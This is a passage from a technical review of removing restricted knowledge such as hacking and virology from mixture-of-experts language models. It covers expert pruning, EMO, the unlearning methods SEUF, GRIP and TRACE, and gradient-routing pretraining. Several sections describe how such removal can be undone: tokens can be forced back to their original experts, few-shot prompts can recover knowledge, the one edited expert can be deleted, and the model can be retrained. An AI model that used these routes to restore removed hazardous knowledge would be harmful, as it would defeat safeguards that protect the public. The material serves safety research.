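For four experts whose outputs divide evenly between two directions, $r$ is 2. In every layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, this measure and two related ones came to at most 63–65% of the number of experts. In a layer of 128, that is roughly 80 distinct experts' worth of output. But these measures average over tokens, and an expert that holds a rare fact about a toxin might look redundant because the fact affects so few of them.

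The third finding is that whole experts may be the wrong unit to keep or delete. As the previous section described, Zhou and colleagues found neurons that specialize by subject but are spread over experts with mixed contents. They then pruned individual neurons across all the experts of a layer. On GLM-4.7-Flash, pruning a quarter of the neurons gave an average score of 71.9 over eleven tasks, while deleting a quarter of the experts with REAP gave 69.0. Most of the difference came from tests of knowledge such as MMLU, where the neuron method scored 69.4 and REAP 61.6. Their coding scores were about equal. This supports the earlier concern that deleting a whole expert also removes unrelated knowledge held in a few of its neurons. However, REAP did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B when half the neurons or experts were deleted.

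In that Qwen experiment, pruning also accidentally produced a model that had mostly lost the ability to write long answers, rather than coding in particular. Zhou and colleagues used text from eleven domains to choose which half of the neurons to keep. The pruned model scored 4.0 on the MBPP coding test and 0.6 on HumanEval. It kept more than 90% of its performance on question answering, but only 36% on written tasks overall. When they instead chose the neurons using written-out answers from five domains, the coding scores were 66.8 and 63.4. Someone who tested the first model only on code and multiple-choice questions would have wrongly concluded that pruning had selectively removed its coding ability.

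A last difficulty is that the remaining experts can learn to do part of the deleted experts' work. To get their best results, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues adjusted the remaining experts so that each layer's output on the sample text came closer to the original layer's. In Mixtral, with half the experts deleted, this raised the score on school math problems from 12.9 to 28.2, compared with 47.6 for the intact model. This repair requires the original model, which someone who downloads a restricted release would not have. They could still train on the forbidden subject directly, and none of these pruning studies measured how fast that would work.

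### Deleting a subject's own experts

Dong and colleagues also ran the experiment that matters most here, as a check on whether DeepSeek-R1 has specialized experts at all. They ranked the experts in each layer by the total weight the router gave them on mathematics, coding and science questions. Then they deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject and outside the top 128 for the other two. The table compares these deletions with models from the same study that keep the best half for one subject. (The second group uses EASY-EP's scores, so the two groups don't rank experts in quite the same way.)

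| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 (math) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Math-only experts deleted | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Coding-only experts deleted | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Science-only experts deleted | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |
| Best half for math kept | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Best half for coding kept | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| Best half for science kept | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 |

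Each deletion lowers the score on the subject it targets by 8 to 12 points and changes the scores on the other two by at most slightly more than 2 points. By the standard of double dissociation, this is good evidence that some of the model's experts matter more to one subject than to the others. It also goes further than the result of Do and colleagues, who turned down 20 biology experts in a smaller model and saw no loss.

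The same deletions fail as restrictions. The model loses only 13% of its mathematics score and 12% of its coding score. The depth for science is 26%, taking chance as 25% because GPQA has four options per question. That figure may be too high, because the questions used to identify the science experts come from a larger set that includes the test questions. When the team repeated the deletions with EASY-EP's scores, the coding loss shrank to about 1 point. The team suggests that the ranked lists overlap more with these scores, so fewer experts qualify for deletion.

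The losses are probably shallow because the selection keeps every expert that another subject also uses heavily, and these shared experts still do most of the processing. Deleting them too would cause larger losses, but it would also damage performance in the other subjects.

The lower half of the table shows what happens when a developer instead keeps the experts for permitted subjects and deletes the rest. Keeping the best half for mathematics deletes 128 experts in every layer without regard for coding, yet the model retains 73% of its coding score. Keeping the best half for science retains 85%. Dong and colleagues suggest that core reasoning experts survive whichever subject they select for. Other abilities suffer far more. With the best half for mathematics, the score falls from 40.5 to 3.5 on operating-system tasks for agents, and from 92.7 to 46.4 on medical licensing questions. So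 deleting the experts a product doesn't need removes a good deal of the model's ability, but the developer has little control over which abilities it loses and how completely.

### EMO, a model that learns to group its experts

All the models so far learned to route tokens for reasons unrelated to removing experts, and a domain's tokens are scattered over many experts. Wang and colleagues released EMO in May 2026 and presented it as a way to run a small part of a large model on a task without keeping the rest in memory. They argue that a model has to learn to separate its experts this way during pretraining, because choosing experts cleverly afterwards can't produce the separation.

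Their training rule is the one introduced earlier, which makes all of a document's tokens choose their experts from one pool. The router picks the pool itself. If $P_i(x_t)$ is the softmax value it gives expert $i$ for the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, the pool consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average:

$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t)\right), \qquad \hat P_i(x_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_i(x_t)}{\sum_{j \in D} P_j(x_t)} & \text{if } i \in D, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

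For example, suppose a document has two tokens, and a layer has four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token. The router gives the first token the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, so the pool is experts 1 and 2, which have the highest averages. Without the pool, the second token would go to expert 4. Instead it must use expert 2, with a new weight of 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. Over many documents, experts 1 and 2 learn to handle whatever that kind of document contains.

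In trial runs on 130 billion tokens, a fixed pool of 32 experts produced a model that worked best with exactly 32. It scored 36.6 on MMLU with the best 32 experts for each subject, but 33.6 with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 (the number of active experts) to 127 (all the experts the router can choose from). The scores then rose to 37.0 with the best 32 and 38.1 with all 128.

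Load balancing was the other obstacle. As the previous section noted, balancing over only a few documents conflicts with the pool, and in EMO it made training unstable. The team instead added up expert use across the documents on all the machines training in parallel.

The final model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared by all tokens. The team trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate. They also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same data.

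To test the model with only some of its experts, they divided MMLU into 16 subject areas and MMLU-Pro into 13. For each area, they ranked the experts by average router value on a sample of the questions, kept the highest-ranked ones in each layer, deleted the rest, and tested the model on other questions from the same area. The table gives average scores across the areas and scores on the school math problems in GSM8K.

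| Test | Ordinary model, all experts | EMO, all experts | EMO, 32 experts | EMO, 16 experts | EMO, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 when it keeps an eighth. The ordinary model loses about 10 and 15 points. From a starting score of 42.4 on MMLU, a 15-point loss leaves about 27, barely better than guessing. EMO's 3-point loss isn't negligible either, because its full score is only 17.8 points above chance and the loss removes about 16% of that margin.

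Choosing which experts to keep is easy. One prompt with a few worked examples was enough to find a good set, and the plain router ranking did about as well as EASY-EP. Keeping random experts instead lowered scores towards chance.

The team's description of the full model as matching the ordinary one is fair for MMLU, but the pool rule slightly lowers scores on other tests. EMO scores 1.9 points lower on GSM8K, 1.8 lower on an average of five tests that require a written answer, and 0.8 lower on nine multiple-choice tests. Each model had only one full training run, so some of these gaps may be chance, but similar gaps appeared in the trial runs on 130 billion tokens.

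Developers may be able to get part of the benefit without starting from scratch. When the team applied the pool rule to the ordinary model only during the last 50 billion tokens, it scored 38.8 on MMLU with 32 experts. The ordinary model scored roughly 32 without the rule, and EMO scored 41.4.

To see what the groups of experts respond to, the team also sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by which experts the router favoured. In the ordinary model, the clusters were grammatical, such as prepositions or definite articles, and each document's tokens were spread across many of them. EMO's clusters had themes such as health, US politics, or film and music reviews, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster. A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, so they are only a rough guide.

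A second check used 24 subjects that other researchers had defined for web pages. In the ordinary model, the patterns of expert use for most pairs of subjects had a cosine similarity above 0.6, while in EMO most were below 0.4, especially in the later layers. The early layers of both models showed little division by subject, so experts there would be poor candidates for deletion.

### Keeping a subject is different from removing it

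EMO's results show that a few experts are enough for a subject. They don't show that the subject disappears when a developer deletes those experts. Write $A_S(K)$ for the model's accuracy on subject $S$ when only the experts in $K$ remain. The EMO team found small sets $K$ for which

$$A_S(K) \approx A_S(\text{all}).$$

A restriction needs something else, namely

$$A_S(\text{all} \setminus K) \approx \text{chance} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{S'}(\text{all} \setminus K) \approx A_{S'}(\text{all}) \text{ for every other subject } S'.$$

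The first statement doesn't imply either of the others. A library with the same chemistry textbook on two floors can close either floor and still lend the book. Bair and colleagues found that their math heads were necessary for the skill but not sufficient. EMO's groups of experts are sufficient, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

There are reasons to doubt that they are. The random pool size helps the model work with any number of experts, but it also spreads knowledge across more of them. With sizes drawn evenly from 8 to 127, about 79% of documents had a pool of more than 32 experts, and the average pool was about half the layer. Medical documents therefore trained many experts outside the core medical group. If a developer deletes the core group, the router will use the next experts in its ranking, which are the ones most likely to have been in the larger pools for the same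 documents. The shared expert and the attention heads also process every medical document, and the developer can't delete them. EMO has no rule that keeps a subject out of the other experts, whereas Jin and colleagues direct hazardous knowledge into particular experts before deleting them.

Other findings are more encouraging. The subjects' patterns of expert use are much further apart in EMO than in the ordinary model, so deleting one subject's experts should at least do less harm to the other subjects. The small sets also did poorly on the miscellaneous questions that MMLU groups under "other". On these, 32 of EMO's experts scored below a model trained from scratch with 32 experts, although they matched or beat it on defined subjects. The team take this as a sign that capabilities are localized, since a set chosen for a mix of topics can't include the experts for all of them. The collapse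 with random experts is weaker evidence of this, because it could mean that the model no longer works at all.

Wang and colleagues list disabling selected experts as future work. They suggest that, instead of filtering the training data, a developer could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in a product for children, or make biomedical knowledge available only under certain conditions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this on EMO.

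Such a test would be easy to run, because the team released both EMO and the matched ordinary model. An experimenter would rank the experts by how much more they are used for one subject than for the others, delete the top 4, 8, 16 and 32 in each layer, and test the result on every subject. Repeating this for all 16 areas of MMLU would give a grid of scores like the one for DeepSeek-R1. If EMO's experts are separable in the way a restriction requires, each deletion should lower the score on its own subject to near chance and barely change the scores on the other 15. Deleting equal numbers of random experts would show how much of any loss is general damage, and repeating the procedure on the ordinary model would show how much the pool rule contributed.

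The experimenter should check neighbouring subjects most closely. EMO groups related subjects together, and its pool rule doesn't require the model to separate virology from harmless cell biology and medicine, so removing virology might well remove those too. The experimenter should also ask for written answers, to catch the kind of failure seen in the smaller Llama models. The next step should be to retrain the reduced model on harmless text and then on a little of the deleted subject. To judge how quickly the knowledge returns, the experimenter should compare the reduced model with one pretrained without that subject.

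EMO's scores would be hard to interpret because the model is small. The EMO team's biology test has 182 questions, so the standard error at EMO's level of accuracy is about 3.7 points, while its average MMLU score is less than 18 points above chance. Its WMDP score would probably be even closer to chance. A better measure for a model this weak is how well it predicts the next token in unseen text on the deleted subject, since every token provides a measurement and there is no score from guessing to correct for.

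## Unlearning inside selected experts, and the routing shift that undermines it

A developer can retrain some experts, rather than delete them, so that they no longer support the restricted subject. Unlearning methods use a forget set of text on the restricted subject and a retain set of ordinary text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Gradient difference also trains it to keep predicting the retain set well.

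RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which comes from Li and colleagues, instead minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)\|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is a token's vector at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are set by hand. The first term turns the vectors of hazardous text into noise that later layers can't use, and the second keeps the vectors of ordinary text where they were.

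On a dense model with 7 billion parameters, an early version of this method lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 and the MMLU score by only 1.5 points. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that unlearning damaged mixture-of-experts models far more. RMU lowered the cybersecurity score of Qwen1.5-MoE from 41.9 to 26.1, almost to chance, but also lowered its MMLU score from 59.8 to 35.6.

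### How the score can fall while the knowledge stays

Suppose tokens about hacking mostly go to expert 7 in some layer. Gradient ascent can make the model predict these tokens badly by changing expert 7's weights. It can also change the router's weights so that expert 7 scores lower on these tokens and they go to expert 12, which contains no knowledge of hacking. Both changes serve the unlearning objective, but in the second case expert 7 keeps its hacking knowledge, and further training damages expert 12, which may have been useful for something else.

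Zhuang and colleagues saw this shift in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Before unlearning, 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the forget set's tokens. As gradient ascent continued, the experts chosen for those tokens overlapped less and less with the original ones.

Another of their experiments shows that the score can be misleading. They applied gradient ascent to the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE and left every expert unchanged. The cybersecurity score fell to 25.3, which looks like complete removal, and MMLU fell to 29.8. But putting the old routers back would restore the original model exactly.

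The obvious remedy is to freeze the routers, but this doesn't freeze their decisions. A router's scores also depend on the token's vector, which includes the output of every earlier layer. If unlearning changes an earlier expert and so moves the vector by $\Delta x$, the scores become

$$W_r(x + \Delta x) = W_r x + W_r\,\Delta x.$$

Suppose the last expert to be selected scores 1.00 and the next one 0.95. If $W_r\,\Delta x$ lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, the two experts swap places, although no router weight has changed. When Zhuang's team trained only the experts, MMLU still fell to 32.4. Researchers who rewrite individual facts in these models face the same problem. *MoEEdit* (2026) reports that naive changes to experts shift the routing, and restricts the changes so that the routers' inputs stay the same.

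### SEUF: editing one expert

SEUF, which Zhuang's team first posted in November 2024, confines unlearning to a single expert. To choose the expert, they run the model on a sample of the forget set and calculate an affinity score for each expert,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{T \in F}\Big(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} g_i(x)\Big),$$

where $F$ is the sample, $|F|$ is the number of texts in it, $|T|$ is the number of tokens in text $T$, and $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for expert $i$ on token $x$ (zero if the expert doesn't run). An expert that receives a weight of 0.3 on half the tokens and doesn't run on the rest scores 0.15. SEUF then trains only the highest-scoring expert and its row in the router, using RMU or any other unlearning method.

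An extra term, the anchor loss, keeps the router from sending the tokens elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \|g - a\|^2.$$

Here $g$ contains the router's weights for the experts in that layer, and $a$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. The table shows the RMU results, including a control in which the team edited a randomly chosen expert.

| Model and test | Intact | RMU | RMU with SEUF | RMU on a random expert |
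|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP cybersecurity | 41.9 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | 59.8 | 35.6 | 53.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP cybersecurity | 38.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU | 55.5 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 51.8 |

On Qwen, SEUF cuts the MMLU loss from 24 points to 6 and removes 98% of the above-chance cybersecurity score. Editing a random expert removes only 41%. On DeepSeek, SEUF also protects MMLU, but the share removed drops from 98% to 72%.

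Zhuang and colleagues conclude that choosing the expert by affinity is crucial, and they cite the Qwen result. The DeepSeek result doesn't support this, because editing a random expert there lowered the cybersecurity score 1.4 points more than editing the chosen one did. That difference is small enough to be noise, and the team ran each experiment only once. The affinity score is an average router weight, which was one of the statistics that failed to predict an expert's importance in the tests by Engmann and colleagues.

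The anchor loss seems to contribute little. When DeepSeek was made to forget facts about celebrities, MMLU was 54.4 without the loss and 54.9 with it, and forgetting was complete both times. This makes sense if most of the benefit comes from editing a single layer, because the earlier layers stay the same and the router in the edited layer receives the same input as before.

The SEUF paper's claim that editing one expert is better than editing several also has limited support. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek, editing six experts in different layers left MMLU at 25.7, compared with 51.0 for one expert. But in the same paper, ESFT, a method that picks several experts in each layer, scored 27.4 on cybersecurity and 51.1 on MMLU with the same model, almost identical to SEUF's 27.0 and 51.0.

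One expert in one layer, with 0.06% of the model's parameters, also probably doesn't hold everything the model knows about hacking. When the team tried the top expert from different layers on the celebrity facts, an expert with less than half the highest affinity score preserved MMLU about as well as the best one. If experts in many layers work equally well, the edit probably disrupts the model's processing of the subject and leaves most of the knowledge in place.

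### GRIP: holding the routing in place

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, allow unlearning to change all the experts but restrict the routers. They measure the routing shift by the Jaccard similarity between the experts chosen before and after unlearning. For each token, this is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, and the average over tokens is the routing stability:

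$$\text{RS} = \text{average of } \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}.$$

If five of a token's eight experts stay the same, the two sets share five of 11 distinct experts, a score of 0.45. RMU alone scored 0.43 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it changed about three of the eight experts for a typical token.

One version of GRIP restricts each update to the router during training. If $u_j$ is the change to expert $j$'s row, the version requires

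$$u_j \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if } x \text{ used expert } j, \qquad u_j \cdot x \le \tau \;\text{ otherwise,}$$

for every retain token $x$ in the current batch. The margin $\tau$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest score among the selected experts. An expert that scores 0.4 where the cutoff is 1.0 may therefore gain up to 0.6, which leaves the selection unchanged. The other version lets unlearning run freely and then recalculates the routers. If $X$ holds the retain tokens' vectors before unlearning and $\tilde X$ holds them afterwards, it finds new router weights with $W_r'\tilde X \approx W_r X$, so the old scores return. The first version makes training take 1.71 times as long and the second 1.21 times.

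The table gives the results on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows the altered model's cybersecurity score when the experimenters forced it to use the experts the original router would have chosen.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Routing stability | Score with original experts forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 37 |
| RMU, routers frozen | 26 | 32 | 0.57 | not reported |
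| RMU with SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 | 33 |
| RMU with GRIP, during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 27 |
| RMU with GRIP, after training | 28 | 66 | 0.99 | not reported |

The forcing test is the most direct evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in the experts and routes tokens away from it. Sending tokens back to their old experts recovers 11 points of accuracy with plain RMU and 3 with GRIP. Zhu and colleagues describe this increase as the fraction of forgotten questions recovered, but by their definition it is a difference in accuracy. They don't report the model's cybersecurity score before unlearning, so we can't tell what share of the lost knowledge the 11 points represent.

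They also tested the two differences between SEUF and GRIP separately. Replacing SEUF's soft penalty with GRIP's hard constraint, while still editing one expert, raised routing stability to 0.96 but left 7 points recoverable. Keeping the soft penalty but editing all the experts also left 7 points recoverable, and it lowered the MMLU score to 47. Making both changes left only 3 points recoverable.

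Adding five worked examples to the prompt also undid more of SEUF's unlearning than GRIP's, raising SEUF's cybersecurity score from 25 to 33 and GRIP's from 24 to 28. Zhuang's team had found that an automated search for adversarial prompts recovered nothing, but that test used the celebrity facts, not the cybersecurity questions.

GRIP's explanation is incomplete, because its routing stability and constraints cover only retain text, so hazardous tokens may still move to other experts. Zhu's team argue that the constraints indirectly limit this movement, because retain and hazardous text share the same router rows. When the team constrained the routing of both kinds of text, the cybersecurity score fell only to 31.

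It is also unclear why the training version works so well. Its constraints limit changes to the router's weights, but not drift in the router's inputs. A frozen router satisfies them too, since an update of zero changes no scores, yet freezing gave a stability of only 0.57. Something else must be offsetting the drift, perhaps the retain term, which can still change the router in ways the constraints allow.

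The comparison on Qwen1.5-MoE, the model Zhuang's team used, is hard to interpret. GRIP's MMLU scores are 61 and 63, compared with 53 for SEUF, but Zhuang's team measured only 59.8 for the intact model. A different prompt format may explain why GRIP's scores are higher than the intact model's. Without the intact model's score in the same format as GRIP's, we can't tell how much GRIP lowered the MMLU score.

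### TRACE: protecting the experts that ordinary text rarely reaches

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trace the damage to another effect of routing. A retain set can protect an expert only through tokens that reach it. With gradient difference, the training signal for expert $j$ is

$$-\,p_j^{\text{forget}}\,\bar g_j^{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,p_j^{\text{retain}}\,\bar g_j^{\text{retain}},$$

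where each $p_j$ is the share of that set's tokens for which the expert runs, each $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient from those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain term. Suppose an expert runs for 40% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens. If the average gradients are equally large and $\lambda$ is 1, the pressure to forget is 20 times as strong as the pressure to retain. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would balance this expert, but would make the retain term 20 times too strong for an expert that both sets use equally.

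The TRACE method applies a standard outlier rule to select the experts that the forget set uses unusually often, and trains only those. It then gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that reach the selected experts, so that each expert's weighted use on the retain set comes closer to its use on the forget set.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE lowered the cybersecurity score from 42.4 to 27.5 and the biology score from 65.4 to 26.6, while MMLU fell only from 59.5 to 58.2. When Xie and colleagues ran SEUF on the same task, MMLU fell to 49.2. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU was 56.7 for the intact model, 55.4 after TRACE, and 45.5 after SEUF.

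Most of the improvement comes from selecting the experts. Plain gradient difference left Qwen's MMLU score at 23.0, restricting it to the selected experts raised the score to 57.3, and reweighting raised it to 58.2. On DeepSeek, the corresponding scores were 37.2, 53.4 and 55.4. The mismatch that Xie's team describe is real, but correcting it adds little. Their results also weaken the case for editing only one expert, since TRACE edits several and loses less.

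Reweighting does save the developer from collecting harmless text close to the restricted subject. With general Wikipedia text as the retain set, TRACE did about as well as gradient difference did with a retain set chosen from biology and cybersecurity. But Xie's team measured the general ability of the WMDP-altered models only by their MMLU average, which could hide losses in subjects close to the target. In the dense model that Li's team altered, MMLU's virology and computer security scores fell sharply although the average barely moved.

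No one has tested GRIP and TRACE against each other, and they are based on different accounts of where the problem lies. Xie's team did not measure routing stability or force tokens back to their original experts, so TRACE's low WMDP scores could still come partly from a routing shift.

### Knowing where to edit

Later results suggest that unlearning doesn't have to damage MoE models severely. Jin and colleagues applied plain RMU to three newer models after searching for good settings. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 57.6 to 27.5 and MMLU only from 82.4 to 81.8, although the score on school math problems fell by 9 points. Zhu's team saw MMLU fall to 35 on a model of similar size, so poor settings may have caused part of the earlier damage. Jin's team did not test SEUF, GRIP or TRACE, and did not report how far RMU shifted the routing.

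Routing statistics help a developer limit collateral loss by narrowing the edit to a small part of the model. They are less useful for removing knowledge because, as Jin's team point out, these methods overwrite values inside experts that the released model keeps. None of the studies of SEUF, GRIP or TRACE tested whether retraining the altered models brought the knowledge back. This is a serious omission, since Jin's team found that ordinary fine-tuning undoes much of what RMU removes.

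SEUF changes only one expert and one router row, about 9 million of Qwen1.5-MoE's 14.3 billion parameters. A company could therefore give authorized users the original expert as a small patch, but an attacker who downloads the weights also has only one expert to repair.

The attacker might not need to train the model. With RMU, the edited expert restricts the model by adding noise to the vectors of hazardous text, so deleting that expert would stop the noise. The router would then send those tokens to the expert it ranks next, and the pruning experiments suggest that a model usually works without any single expert. Zhuang's team did not test this, although it would take only a few minutes.

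## Assigning knowledge to removable modules during pretraining

Unlearning starts from a finished model, in which nobody chose where the knowledge is stored. Boglioni and colleagues did better by deciding in advance which weights each part of the data could change. A developer can do the same from the first step of pretraining. The restricted knowledge then collects in weights set aside for it, and the developer can delete those weights to remove it.

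### Choosing which weights a text may change

A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so training on a single sentence about viruses changes weights throughout the model.

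Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling these adjustments with masks. Backpropagation passes the learning signal from each quantity $u$ in the network back to the quantities $v$ that went into it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these steps by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the piece of data $i$:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{\,i}_{(v,u)}\;\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

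If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the signal along that connection. The model still uses all its weights to process the text, so its prediction doesn't change, but training on the text updates only some of them.

The team tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories containing words such as "forest" or "tree", about 20% of the total. They added spare neurons to some layers, then reduced how much the original neurons in those layers could learn from selected tokens in the forest stories. After training, they deleted the spare neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

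When every forest story had a label, gradient routing had no advantage. A model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best, and after a correction for general damage, gradient routing was only about as robust as the unlearning method RMU. Gradient routing did better than filtering when some forest stories had no label. A filter leaves those stories in the training data, and the model learns from them as usual. With half of the forest stories labelled, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that argues for the method. Gradient routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and raised it more when Cloud and colleagues routed more text.

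### Absorption

When some of the relevant text is unlabelled, gradient routing can work better than filtering because of an effect called absorption. Training on labelled text builds features in the assigned region that also help predict related text. When the model later trains on related text without a label, these features reduce the error that the other weights would otherwise learn from. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. If the assigned neurons raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient passed back to the rest of the model falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

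This only works if the assigned region is active while the model trains on the unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each domain its own expert and runs only that expert on the domain's text. In the same test, DEMix's forest expert never ran on the unlabelled forest stories, so the general expert learned them instead.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and confined what it learned from the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed to it.

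A test on virology is closer to what a developer would need. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the team routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first hurt the model's performance on general web text even more than on virology text. The team repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two virology documents to simulate an attack. The loss on virology text stayed 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens, the virology figure was still 0.171, so the neurons had stored information about more than those words. But an increase of 0.182 lowers the typical probability of the right token by only about 17%, and retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

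### SGTM and imperfect labels

Missing labels are a practical problem because accurate ones are expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) built a filter for hazardous biology in pretraining data. The filter can catch 98% of its target, but at that setting only 44% of the text it flags is about hazardous biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason to look for a method that tolerates errors better. Its method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in every layer for the restricted subject. SGTM treats text in one of three ways, depending on the label.

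| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | All | Assigned weights only |
| General | All except the assigned weights | General weights only |
| None | All | All |

Setting the assigned weights to zero while training on general text prepares the model for their deletion. On restricted text, SGTM calculates every gradient as usual and then discards those of the general weights. The masks in the 2024 experiments blocked gradients during backpropagation, which changed what the earlier layers learned. They also let restricted text change the matrices that write a feed-forward network's output to the residual stream.

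Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject, and hid the labels of some of the Spanish text. Filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a little Spanish, while SGTM's effect declined slowly. To measure how much Spanish reached the general weights, the team asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well:

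$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled restricted tokens in training}}.$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the 64-million-parameter model with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

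The team also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled stories would change each set of weights. Spanish stories changed the Spanish weights far more than English stories did. But Spanish stories also changed the general weights almost as much as English stories did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The team suggest that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

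A second experiment, on Wikipedia, is a better test because English and Spanish are easy to tell apart. The team trained models with 254 million parameters and tried to remove knowledge of biology, a subject that makes up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one label, so biology inside an article on medicine was not labelled as biology. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. Its loss on general knowledge was slightly higher than an unfiltered model's, equivalent to training with 5 to 6% less computation.

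Readers of the forum post had objected that gradient routing reduces general performance and that nobody had tested whether routed models resist relearning. The Wikipedia experiment measured the performance loss and tested relearning. The team retrained each model on an even mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or SGTM. The whole training set contains only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two thirds of that amount to undo the strict filter or SGTM.

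Some of this resistance comes from SGTM's weaker general ability. In the later stages, SGTM relearned biology at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model that the team had stopped training early, at the same general loss as SGTM.

### GRAM, with one module for each subject

In these experiments SGTM removed one subject. Roland and colleagues wanted to switch several subjects on and off independently. Their design, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds its small module for each subject to a normal feed-forward network, the core, so that each layer's feed-forward output is

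$$y = E_{\text{core}}(x) + \sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the module for subject $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In the 800-million-parameter model described below, each module is a tenth as wide as the core.

When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, but all the weights outside the modules, including the attention heads, learn only some of the time, with a probability the developer sets. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and one randomly chosen module sometimes runs and learns too, with a separate probability that is also set in advance. This trains the core to work with or without a module.

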